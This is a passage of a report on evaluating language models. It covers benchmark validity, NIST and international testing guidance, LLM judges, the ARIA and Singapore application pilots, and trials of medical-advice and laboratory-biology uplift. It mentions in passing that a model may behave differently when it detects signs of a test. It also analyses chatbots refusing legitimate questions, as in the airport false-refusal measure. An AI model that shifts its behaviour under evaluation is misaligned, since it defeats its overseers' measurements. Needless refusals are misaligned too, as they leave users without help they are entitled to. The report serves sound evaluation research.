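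### Whether the questions measure the right thing

We can use statistics to estimate a model's generalized accuracy on all multiple-choice science questions of the same kind from its answers to 198 of them. Even a precise estimate can't show that such questions measure what we care about.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, selected from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts examined how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims. Few of the benchmarks used real tasks or statistical tests. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and the reviewers accepted quite modest evidence, such as a claim that the design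 captured users' intentions better.

About 39% of benchmarks also chose questions at least partly because they were easy to get. This was the only selection method for 12.3% and one of several for another 27.0%. (Only the 27.0% figure appears in the paper's recommendations.) Convenient questions may be unusual in some way. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score may not predict how it handles numbers that are harder to work with.

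The review's percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently examined the same 46 papers agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. Still, the weaknesses were so common that a few disagreements over how to classify papers would hardly change the overall findings.

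The rankings that cast doubt on BBQ as a measure of bias also revealed problems with other benchmarks. Among the 39 safety benchmarks that Desai and colleagues ran, rankings on tests of the same concept often agreed only weakly. Among the 17 capability benchmarks, rankings on reasoning tests often agreed as closely with rankings on knowledge tests as with each other. In some cases, rankings agreed more closely when tests shared a format, such as multiple choice, than when they shared a subject.

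Because safety benchmarks agree only weakly, a developer who reports a good result on one has given little evidence of how the model would do on another with the same label. Weak agreement doesn't prove that any particular benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues note that two tests may define a concept differently, and both definitions may be reasonable.

### Draft guidance on running a benchmark

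NIST has also drafted voluntary practical guidance, mainly for technical staff who test models. It released the first public draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026, and invited comments until 31 March in an accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance appears to still be a draft as of December 2026. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on a draft about another kind of test, human uplift studies.

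AI 800-2 divides evaluation into three stages. The first is to decide what the evaluation is for and then pick a benchmark that suits it, which many people do in the reverse order. In the second, the evaluator sets the procedure, runs the test, records the settings and looks for bugs. The third is statistical analysis and reporting, where NIST asks evaluators to account for both sources of variation in Miller's formula, share details of the test and claim only what the results support. NIST describes publishing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

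In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, added its own guidance, *Best Practice*. It builds on the NIST draft but is written for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed the guidance around a meeting in Seoul and plans to turn next to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The guidance excludes red teaming, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results. It covers only benchmark testing, the kind of test most likely to tempt people into claims about risk.

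Much of the advice concerns ordinary faults that can ruin a result. The company hosting a model may run a compressed version that performs worse than the original. A model may find the answers online or in a file left in the test environment. It may also behave differently if it detects signs of a test. The network therefore advises evaluators to start with small runs, compare the results with published scores and read the transcripts, especially where the model failed.

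*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a score, so there was no other score to check it against. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. These figures come from public databases, which may omit settings that some evaluators recorded, but readers comparing models have to rely on what is public.

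### Drawing out a model's best performance

In the network's guidance, elicitation does not always aim for a model's best performance, since some evaluations concern typical use. An evaluator might, for example, reword confusing instructions. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, use "elicitation" to mean the chance that a prompt triggers a behaviour.

The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a model's score. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its average score is 30%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is 97%. The 97% figure is relevant to a criminal who can keep trying and recognise a working answer, but a patient who asks a medical question once needs the 30% figure. The network asks evaluators to choose the measure that fits their purpose and state which one they used.

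Elicitation can also inflate a score. If an evaluator tries 50 prompts and reports the best result, that result partly reflects luck and a prompt fitted to those particular questions. The guidance calls using the same data for tuning and for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests dividing the questions into three groups: a handful, perhaps two to five, to examine closely and see how the model behaves; 70–80% for trying out prompts and settings; and the remaining 20–30% for a single final test.

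On a small benchmark, this removes a bias but makes the result much noisier. A quarter of GPQA-Diamond is about 50 questions, and at a score of 80% the standard error on 50 questions is 5.7 points, twice that on the full set. The network recognises that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

Splitting the benchmark won't help if its questions were in the model's training data. Avoiding that problem requires private questions, like those NIST's evaluation service uses. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that outside researchers can contribute datasets to the service and, in return, see how leading models compare on them.

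### Checking automated graders

Software can mark multiple-choice answers by matching letters, but open-ended answers need judgement. Evaluators increasingly leave this to another language model, called an LLM judge, which uses a written marking scheme. An LLM judge can mark thousands of answers overnight, but it can also be biased in a consistent direction, and marking more answers does not reduce that bias.

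The network tells evaluators to compare the machine judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample. It also suggests using the comparison in a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, this method adds the average difference between human and machine marks in the sample to the machine's average over everything.

Suppose a judge marks 4,000 chatbot answers and passes 90%. Doctors and the judge then both mark another 200 answers. The judge again passes 90%, but the doctors pass only 84%. Subtracting this six-point difference from the judge's score on the 4,000 answers gives a corrected estimate of 84%. If the doctors and the judge disagreed on only 16 of the 200 answers, the standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 from the doctors' 200 marks alone. Using the judge therefore makes the estimate more precise, even though the judge's score was six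 points too high.

A flawed judge is harder to correct when the harm is rare, because the human sample may contain no examples of it. If the judge in the 3,000-trial test misses one harmful output in five, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, or from 10,000 to 12,500 failures a day. But the developer would need a collection of known harmful outputs to discover that miss rate.

Automation may also influence what people choose to test. The network warns that automation favours qualities a machine can score easily over the ones an evaluator wants to know about. It recommends that evaluators give a separate justification for the decision to automate.

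### What critics wanted added

The consultation on AI 800-2 produced two substantial criticisms. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft concentrates on capability and gives too little attention to reliability. Suppose two AI agents have the same average score, each completing 70% of a set of tasks. One always fails the same 30%, so its owner can avoid giving it those tasks. The other has a 70% chance of completing each task. If both attempt every task five times, the first will succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, but the second on only about 17%.

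The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They measured whether an agent behaved consistently, kept working despite rewording and technical faults, could predict when it was likely to fail, and avoided severe errors. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks.

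NIST's draft discusses repeated trials, but mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton University researchers want repetition to be a basic requirement because the variation between trials is itself a result. I think AI 800-3 supports this view.

The table problems and the logic task in BIG-Bench Hard had the same average, 83%, which did not show that they differed in this kind of consistency.

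The other criticism came from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights groups, which wrote that the draft does not explain how to test for discrimination. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on its own test of whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas based on race. NFHA found that the most important decisions came at the start, in defining what to measure. An evaluator who doesn't ask about discrimination then can miss it even if they follow every later step correctly.

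The groups want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and health care to check for disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means that a model responds differently when only a protected characteristic changes, such as a homebuyer's race. Disparate impact means that a practice applied to everyone leaves one group worse off. Automated benchmarks suit disparate treatment quite well, since the evaluator can compare matched pairs of prompts. Because disparate impact depends on what happens to people afterwards, the groups also ask for field testing and monitoring after release.

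The letter gives no figures from the housing test, so it can't show how common steering was. It reports that automated scoring missed invented content and faults in the prompt templates, and that NFHA staff found these problems only by reading the raw data. The alliance also warns that a supplier may withdraw the model used as the judge, which would break the evaluation and make later scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

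## Two pilots that tested applications in their setting: ARIA and Singapore

Benchmarks leave out the user and often the product built around the model. Two government-backed pilots tested whole applications instead. In the United States, NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) had people use chatbots for set tasks. It began testing in autumn 2024 and published its results in November 2025. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot paired organisations that use generative AI with firms that test it.

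### Spoilers, recipes and travel plans as stand-ins

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the ARIA pilot. Each application had to handle at least one of three harmless scenarios. NIST did not want testers to handle real personal data or dangerous biological information, so Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, designed safe tasks that require the same kind of behaviour from a chatbot.

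In the TV Spoilers scenario, the chatbot must discuss a series without revealing anything beyond the episode the user has reached. This stands in for protecting privileged information, such as personal data, company secrets or details of dangerous materials. In Meal Planner, the chatbot adapts recipes to the user's diet, allergies and preferences, which tests for the risk that a system serves some groups worse than others. In Pathfinder, the chatbot plans travel, and the risk is that it confabulates, for example by inventing a landmark or giving a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu.

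For each scenario, NIST specified what the chatbot should tell the user and what it should withhold. For example, a chatbot violates its guardrail if it gives away an ending or refuses to describe an episode the user has already seen. If wrongly refusing didn't count as a violation, a chatbot could get a perfect safety score by refusing every question.

It isn't clear how well the stand-ins represent the real risks. Developers train models heavily to refuse questions about weapons but have little reason to train them to withhold spoilers for later seasons of *Friends*. A chatbot that reveals spoilers might therefore still reliably refuse dangerous questions about biology. Checking this would require testing the same applications on both the stand-ins and the real risks and comparing the results, which the pilot couldn't do because NIST chose to avoid dangerous content.

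### Three ways of testing the same chatbot

Each application went through three levels of testing. The first, model testing, checked whether it did what its developer claimed. NIST kept the script for each scenario short because Schwartz and colleagues assumed that developers had already tested their applications extensively. There were three prompts about *Friends*, five about a weekend trip to Baltimore, and eight about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. The meal prompts included changes to suit a vegetarian, a nut allergy, coeliac disease or a budget of $50, and a request for the food "the more raw, the better".

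The second level was red teaming. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, recruited the red teamers, and any US resident aged 18 or over could enter the online qualifying round, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). NIST told the red teamers to make the guardrails fail in either direction. Afterwards they reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and whether it was obvious when an attack worked.

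In field testing, people chose their own series, meal or trip and stopped when they had the information they needed. They then rated the application's answers and said how likely they were to watch the series, cook the meal or take the trip. Those likelihood ratings record only intentions, but benchmarks don't collect such data at all.

Field tests also make it harder for developers to train a model on the test questions, even by accident, because the varied prompts of thousands of testers are hard to anticipate (*Reality Check*, 2025). The pilot was much smaller. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which describes how NIST scored three of the applications, reports only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. If a fault affects one user in ten, there is a 14% chance that none of 19 testers will encounter it. Schwartz and colleagues expected that later rounds might involve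 several thousand people.

### What the annotators found

Seven trained annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot, making 1,582 annotations in all. They used five categories:

- **Risk assessment:** whether a risk was present and whether the chatbot violated a guardrail.
- **Dialogue dynamics:** how the conversation developed and ended.
- **Content characterisation:** whether the answers were informative and relevant.
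- **Interaction style:** whether the chatbot came across as confident, persuasive or evasive.
- **Dialogue utility:** whether the answers were useful and up to date.

The work was uneven. Risk assessment received 964 annotations, while content characterisation received 65 and dialogue dynamics 62.

The four risk annotators initially recorded 185 guardrail violations and 445 cases without one, so violations made up 29% of the definite answers. They could not decide in another 111 cases, and in 223 they recorded no decision because of an earlier answer. NIST's *ARIA Annotation* describes a feedback and calibration stage meant to make the annotators apply the scheme in the same way. The calibrated results contain 267 judgements, of which 49 (18%) were violations.

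The two sets may not cover the same dialogues, so the difference does not show how much calibration changed the annotators' judgments. But the measurement isn't yet stable if the violation rate can be 29% or 18% depending on which stage of the process it comes from.

Neither percentage is an estimate of how often a chatbot would fail in normal use, because the dialogues include deliberate attacks. The totals also combine leaks with needless refusals. A developer would have to count these separately before changing the chatbot, since a stricter filter would reduce the leaks but probably increase the refusals.

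### How the meal planner scored 6.30

NIST combined the annotators' labels and the testers' answers into a score called the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). The method converts each label and answer to a number from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk, then combines the numbers in stages, using a branching structure that Greenberg and colleagues call a measurement tree. The pilot's trees covered only the risk that an application is not valid and reliable, meaning that it does not consistently do what it is meant to do.

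The example scores that NIST (2025) published make it possible to follow the calculation. In model testing, the meal planner scored 9.00 for not operating as claimed, 7.00 for answers that did not address the question, 5.33 for guardrail violations, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for user dissatisfaction. Annotators supplied all five scores, including the last. The score for model testing is their average:

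(9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 = 6.30.

For red teaming, the annotators' labels averaged 3.74 and the red teamers' own answers averaged 3.05. The red-teaming score is the mean of the two, 3.39. The field-testing score of 2.80 is likewise the mean of 3.56 from the annotators and 2.03 from the testers. The overall score is the highest of the three results, so it is also 6.30.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
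|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because each did a different task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. The table therefore does not show that the meal planner was riskier than the travel planner. It is more useful for comparing one application's results across the three kinds of test.

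The travel planner scored 0.72 in model testing but 2.88 in red teaming. The extra items in red teaming, such as unnatural dialogue, do not explain the rise, because the red-teaming average on the five items that both tests shared was 3.04. A developer who ran only the scripted model tests would have seen perfect scores on three of those five items.

The meal planner did much worse on the script than with people. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: users missed faults that the annotators noticed, the application struggled with automated single prompts, or the script did not resemble how people plan meals. The first reason is less convincing because the annotators also labelled the field-test conversations, and their average on the same five items was 2.84, still far below 6.30.

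The script may be part of the problem. One scripted question is why there is no cheese in the ingredients, which makes sense only if an earlier answer left cheese out. Chance is another possible explanation, because the high scores came from small samples.

### What the averages and the maximum conceal

Taking the highest of the three results is cautious because good results in two tests cannot offset a bad one in the third. However, it makes the meal planner's overall score depend entirely on eight scripted prompts, which NIST intended only as a check on claimed functions. The red-teaming score could have almost doubled without changing the overall score. The highest of three noisy scores also tends to be too high, because it is often the one that chance has raised.

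The TV application shows how much the choice between a median and a mean can matter. In field testing, its users' ratings were 5.00 each for unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, 1.67 for inaccurate and 0.0 for revealing spoilers. NIST used the median of these ratings, 5.00, rather than the mean, 3.33. With the mean, the field-testing score would drop from 4.29 to 3.46, red teaming would have the highest score, and the overall score would be 3.55.

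The median is also unaffected by how low the spoiler rating was, though spoilers were the reason for the scenario. The typical field tester reported no spoilers, whereas the annotators gave the application 3.26 for guardrail violations in field testing. Schwartz and colleagues had planned to study such differences between what users are exposed to and what they notice. Someone who has not seen an episode may not recognise a spoiler, and the annotators also counted needless refusals as violations.

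Averaging also gives very different faults equal weight. Suppose a meal planner puts nuts in a recipe for an allergic user in one conversation out of 20 and is otherwise perfect. If each violation counts as 10, its guardrail score is 0.5, and its average over five items is 0.1. A harmless chatbot that scored 5 for stilted dialogue and zero on the other four items would average 1.0, ten times worse. NIST intends to explore weighting the items.

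Some items may not have measured differences between the applications. For low-value information, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. A travel planner, a television guide and a meal planner are unlikely to pad their answers to almost exactly the same degree. Whatever the cause, these scores raised the annotators' averages for all three applications.

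These problems are easier to find because NIST published the lower levels of the tree. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, is quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* as saying that "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient". Still, NIST decided which items measured validity and reliability only after testing ended. It plans to make that decision at the design stage in future, which would make it harder for the results to influence the choice. Greenberg and colleagues also say the index still needs formal validation.

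NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the CoRIx score for oversight or certification. NIST does not set thresholds in its evaluations (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024, *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*), so no CoRIx score counts as a pass.

### From one pilot to a general method

NIST has since published two documents to help other organisations design tests of this kind. On 7 August 2026, it opened comments on a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The draft sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own aims. The finished assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", consists of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. A field test would presumably be an Event, and the accuracy of an application's answers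 might be a Block.

The method is meant for many types of AI, from simple statistical models to agents. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with one-size-fits-all tests. Marks thinks it could be useful to managers who rely on checklists (*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, 2026). However, organisations will choose different Events and Blocks, so their results may not be comparable. The comment period closed on 6 October.

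The second, more specific document is the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which NIST published on 18 September 2026. It sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for a single AI application. It could help other teams repeat the procedure, a step towards finding out whether different laboratories get the same result.

### Seventeen applications and sixteen testing firms

Singapore's pilot tested applications that organisations already used or planned to use, whereas NIST invented its scenarios. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each organisation named the risks that worried it most, and an outside firm then tested for some of them. The rules required a test of the whole application, not just the model inside it, and excluded experimental prototypes and reviews of paperwork.

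The 17 applications came from ten industries, including banking, health care and technology. About half of the 33 participating organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest in eight other places. Sixteen of the applications were already live, seven of them in a trial version or for a limited group of users, so most of the pilot was testing after release. Twelve applications served an organisation's own staff, and in 12 cases a person checked or used the output before it took effect.

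Most organisations were chiefly worried about inaccurate or incomplete answers. Breaches of industry rules and unsafe content came next. The testers used simulated situations for ten applications, purpose-made test data for nine, red teaming for seven and standard benchmarks for only five. Many combined several methods. A benchmark could test for toxic language, for example, but it could not show whether a bank's chatbot correctly answered questions about the bank's own documents.

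The tests were small, partly because it took so long to decide what to test. Most firms used a few hundred test cases, although two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many exercises took 50–100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took several hundred hours.

### A health chatbot and an airport's false refusals

Synapxe, Singapore's public health-technology agency, entered its HealthHub chatbot in the pilot. It was mainly concerned about content that could harm someone's wellbeing, for instance on mental health, health habits or alcohol. The testing firm AIDX tested the chatbot on general content-safety benchmarks and used a points scale to rate how well it blocked requests that broke Synapxe's policy.

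This measures one safeguard but not whether the chatbot gives good health advice. A chatbot that blocks every question about alcohol would do well on the test but would not help a user who asks whether it is safe to drink while taking a particular medicine.

Changi Airport wanted to test its AskMax chatbot, which answers travellers' questions, for both harmful content and false refusals, where the chatbot declines a question it should answer. Guardrails AI, one of its two testing firms, worked with airport staff to describe different kinds of traveller, then used a language model to write large numbers of realistic questions that those travellers might ask. The other firm, PRISM Eval, made thousands of adversarial attempts across six areas of content safety.

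The airport measured the percentage of refused questions that were legitimate, meaning within the chatbot's remit and answerable from the documents it could search. Suppose the chatbot refuses 600 of 10,000 questions, including 150 legitimate ones, so the false-refusal figure is 25%. If the airport then tightens the filter and the chatbot refuses 1,200 of the same 10,000 questions, including 300 legitimate ones, the figure is still 25%, but twice as many legitimate questions go unanswered.

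Dividing by all legitimate questions would show the rise from 1.7% to 3.3%. But the tighter filter also cuts the number of improper requests that get through from 550 to 100. The airport would need both error rates to decide whether the change was worthwhile. Neither Synapxe's points scale nor the airport's percentage would be enough on its own, because the scale covers only the second kind of error and the percentage covers only part of the first.

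### Test data, automated judges and experts

Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Changi General Hospital had historical records for its application, which summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up for each patient. But people had to re-annotate the records before software could use them to mark the application's answers. Other organisations had few records or could not share them for privacy reasons.

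Many testers had to create their own test data, often with another language model. Verify AI, for example, had a model write road safety questions from the document the chatbot used for its answers. This produces plenty of questions quickly, but they probably resemble the document more than they resemble drivers' real questions. A driver may use the wrong term or ask about something the document doesn't cover.

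The testers may have underestimated how much data they need to find rare faults. If a failure occurs 0.01% of the time, 10,000 prompts have only about a 63% chance of catching it, and a 99.99% chance would take about 92,000 prompts. In a guest article in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI mistakenly writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough for 99.99% confidence.

Testers used language models as judges for 13 or 14 of the applications, and human reviewers for about as many (the report's text and table differ by one). The AI Verify Foundation considers automated judges unavoidable for large tests but wants people to check them at the start and over time. Leigh Bates of PwC, one of the testing firms, says a judge may be biased if it uses the same underlying model as the application, though PwC had not seen this in its tests.

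A judge can also apply the wrong standard consistently. "Faithfulness", a common measure for chatbots that look up documents, can mean that the documents support an answer or only that they do not contradict it. If an airport's documents don't mention pets in the lounge, a chatbot's answer that pets are welcome is not contradicted, but it is not supported either. Comparing the judge's marks with an expert's will not reveal the problem if both use the same wrong definition.

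Experts may also know that one fact matters more than all the others. The foundation's example is a summary of a colonoscopy report, which may be worthless if it gets the number of polyps wrong. If a scoring method weights 20 facts equally and only the polyp count is wrong, the summary still scores 95%. Averaging caused the same problem in NIST's index.

At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm SoftServe dealt with this partly by checking steps inside the application. It compared the facts the model extracted with those an expert had identified, then ran the extracted facts through the decision tree behind the medical guidelines to see which recommendation they led to. If a recommendation was wrong, these checks could show whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guidelines. They also used ordinary software instead of a language-model judge. This works well where an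 official guideline leads from facts to a definite answer, but few chatbots have such a guideline.

The foundation found that organisations underestimated how much expert work they would need. Experts had to choose the risks, define good answers, label data, check the judges and interpret the results. Participants asked for shared methods, industry standards, accreditation for testing and more automation. IMDA first responded with a draft starter kit for testing language-model applications, which it released for consultation.

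### Cost, realism and comparability

The Singapore pilot was quicker than ARIA and probably cheaper for each application. An organisation could get results within a month, and none of the participants that disclosed their computing costs reported large ones. ARIA needed recruited testers, trained annotators and its own testing software, and 17 months passed between NIST's announcement of the programme and its report. A company could not wait that long before every update. But much of the work in ARIA went into developing the method, so later rounds could be faster.

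The Singapore pilot tested working products in the organisations' own settings, but often with invented prompts instead of real users. In ARIA, real people talked to the chatbots, but their tasks were artificial and little depended on the answers. Neither pilot measured harm. In Singapore, for example, testing an application's output alone could not show whether the staff who reviewed it would catch many of its errors or trust it too much. Controlled trials with people can measure such effects more directly.

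ARIA's design is better than Singapore's for comparing products, because it uses fixed scenarios and the same items for every application. With seven applications and three scenarios, at least one scenario had three or more entrants, which NIST could in principle have compared. But the example scores cover only one application per scenario, and without a margin of error a ranking would have meant little anyway.

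The Singapore pilot could not produce a ranking because each organisation chose its own risks and measures. IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the test results, which may have made companies more willing to take part. Most of the applications were live, so their owners could have checked whether the faults found in testing matched the complaints and corrections from real use. The published report contains no such comparison, so outsiders cannot tell which testing methods predicted real problems.

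## Two trials with people: medical advice and laboratory biology

Controlled trials can show whether people do a task better with an AI system than without it, which neither pilot could do. Two such trials, one on medical advice and one in a biology laboratory, also let researchers compare how well models do alone with how well people do when using them.

### Medical advice: models at 95%, their users at about a third

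*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), later published in *Nature Medicine*, reports a trial in which 1,298 members of the public were randomly assigned to judge medical scenarios with or without a chatbot. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

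The people and the models judged the same scenarios, so this gap can't come from benchmark questions being unlike the ones people face, which is a common complaint about benchmarks. A benchmark made from these scenarios would have overestimated the users' performance by about 60 points.

A chatbot's medical advice can fail because the user leaves out an important symptom, or because the user passes over the right condition when the chatbot names it. These losses multiply, so if users describe a case well enough for the model to name the condition in 60% of conversations, and accept the suggestion in half of those, only 30% end up with the right answer from the chatbot. This is true however well the model does on a complete description. Even the doctors in the NOHARM study left out good suggestions from the AI, although they had the training to recognise them.

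*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* focuses on what users leave out, which it calls the preformulation gap. Someone has already selected the relevant facts in a written test case, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to find them by asking questions. The paper therefore looks at whether a model asks the key questions before giving advice, and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan. Similarly, *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots that advise patients, holds that the best reply to a vague complaint may be a few questions and a brief precaution rather than a long answer that covers everything.

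Besides a diagnosis, many users want help deciding whether to seek care. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, in which 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional. Models can be much worse at this decision than at diagnosis. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases suitable for care at home. If a borderline case mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the odds that the advice changed were 11.7 times higher (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care. No users took part, so it isn't clear how many of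 these errors a patient would have caught.

The medical trial covers models that were available by 2025. For newer models, the evidence from real users is observational. The ChatGPT histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected run from December 2022 to February 2026, and the safety of the health answers did not improve as OpenAI upgraded its models. But these users were not randomly assigned to models. If people began to trust newer models with harder questions, the models could have improved even though the safety ratings did not.

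### How an uplift study works

The figures of 94.9% and 34.5% show how far users fell short of the models. They do not show whether the chatbots helped, which depends on how well people manage without one. A human uplift study measures this directly:

uplift = average result with the AI system − average result without it.

Uplift can be negative. If a model scores 90% alone, but people get 50% of cases right with it and 55% without it, the uplift is −5 percentage points.

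Researchers begin by defining a threat or a use, including who would use the model, for what, and with what other help. A hospital might consider a patient deciding whether to come in, while a biosecurity team might consider someone without laboratory training who wants to make a virus. The biosecurity team cannot recruit terrorists or let anybody build a weapon, so it needs substitutes for both the people and the task.

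In misuse studies, the control group usually has internet access, because the aim is to measure what a model adds to what anyone can look up. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. Some of their control groups had only basic search or other tools without AI, while others could consult human experts or use alternative software. An uplift of ten points therefore means something very different if the control group could consult an expert rather than only a search engine.

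Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, including in ways that nobody measured. But participants know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations may affect how they perform. Researchers can still keep the people who mark the work from knowing which group each participant was in.

The last step is to reason from the result back to the original threat, and it is easy to conclude too much. A study can usually cover only a few of the routes to a harmful outcome. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

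### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted five tasks that together stood in for this work, using harmless materials.

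The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Before learning which group they were in, everyone had safety training and four hours of training in how to use the models. They received no technical instruction and had to work out for themselves what to do and which materials to ask for.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several from OpenAI, including o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added in roughly the last two weeks of the trial. None had safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

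As further precautions, the team registered its main outcome in advance, blocked AI tools on the control group's laptops and network, and mixed the two groups' samples before marking them. Four people in the control group admitted occasionally using AI, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The team did lower the pass mark for one task after the laboratory work had ended, but before it knew who had been in which group.

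The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may therefore have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by two and a half. The trial found no significant difference, but it did not show that the models had no effect.

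### Nine successes among 153 people

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. To compare success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 90% power and a one-sided 5% test, each group needs roughly

*n* = (1.64 + 1.28)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. The 1.64 comes from allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 1.28 from allowing a 10% chance of missing the effect.

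Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. For those rates, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they planned for. But the rate without the models was 6.6%. Detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to 12.4%, would have required more than 400 people per group. The researchers calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%.

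The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The difference was larger among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025), but the groups may no longer be comparable once people who dropped out are excluded. The researchers also tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for p-values below 0.005 for new causal claims, and both p-values here are well above that.

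After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models probably helped novices start and make progress, without clearly helping more of them to finish.

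For biosecurity, the upper end of the interval matters most. The laboratory trial suggests that models of that period were unlikely to increase success on such tasks tenfold. But it doesn't rule out a doubling, so it can't show that the extra safeguards companies added in 2025 were unnecessary.

Over the eight weeks, participants without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while those with access became less impressed. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

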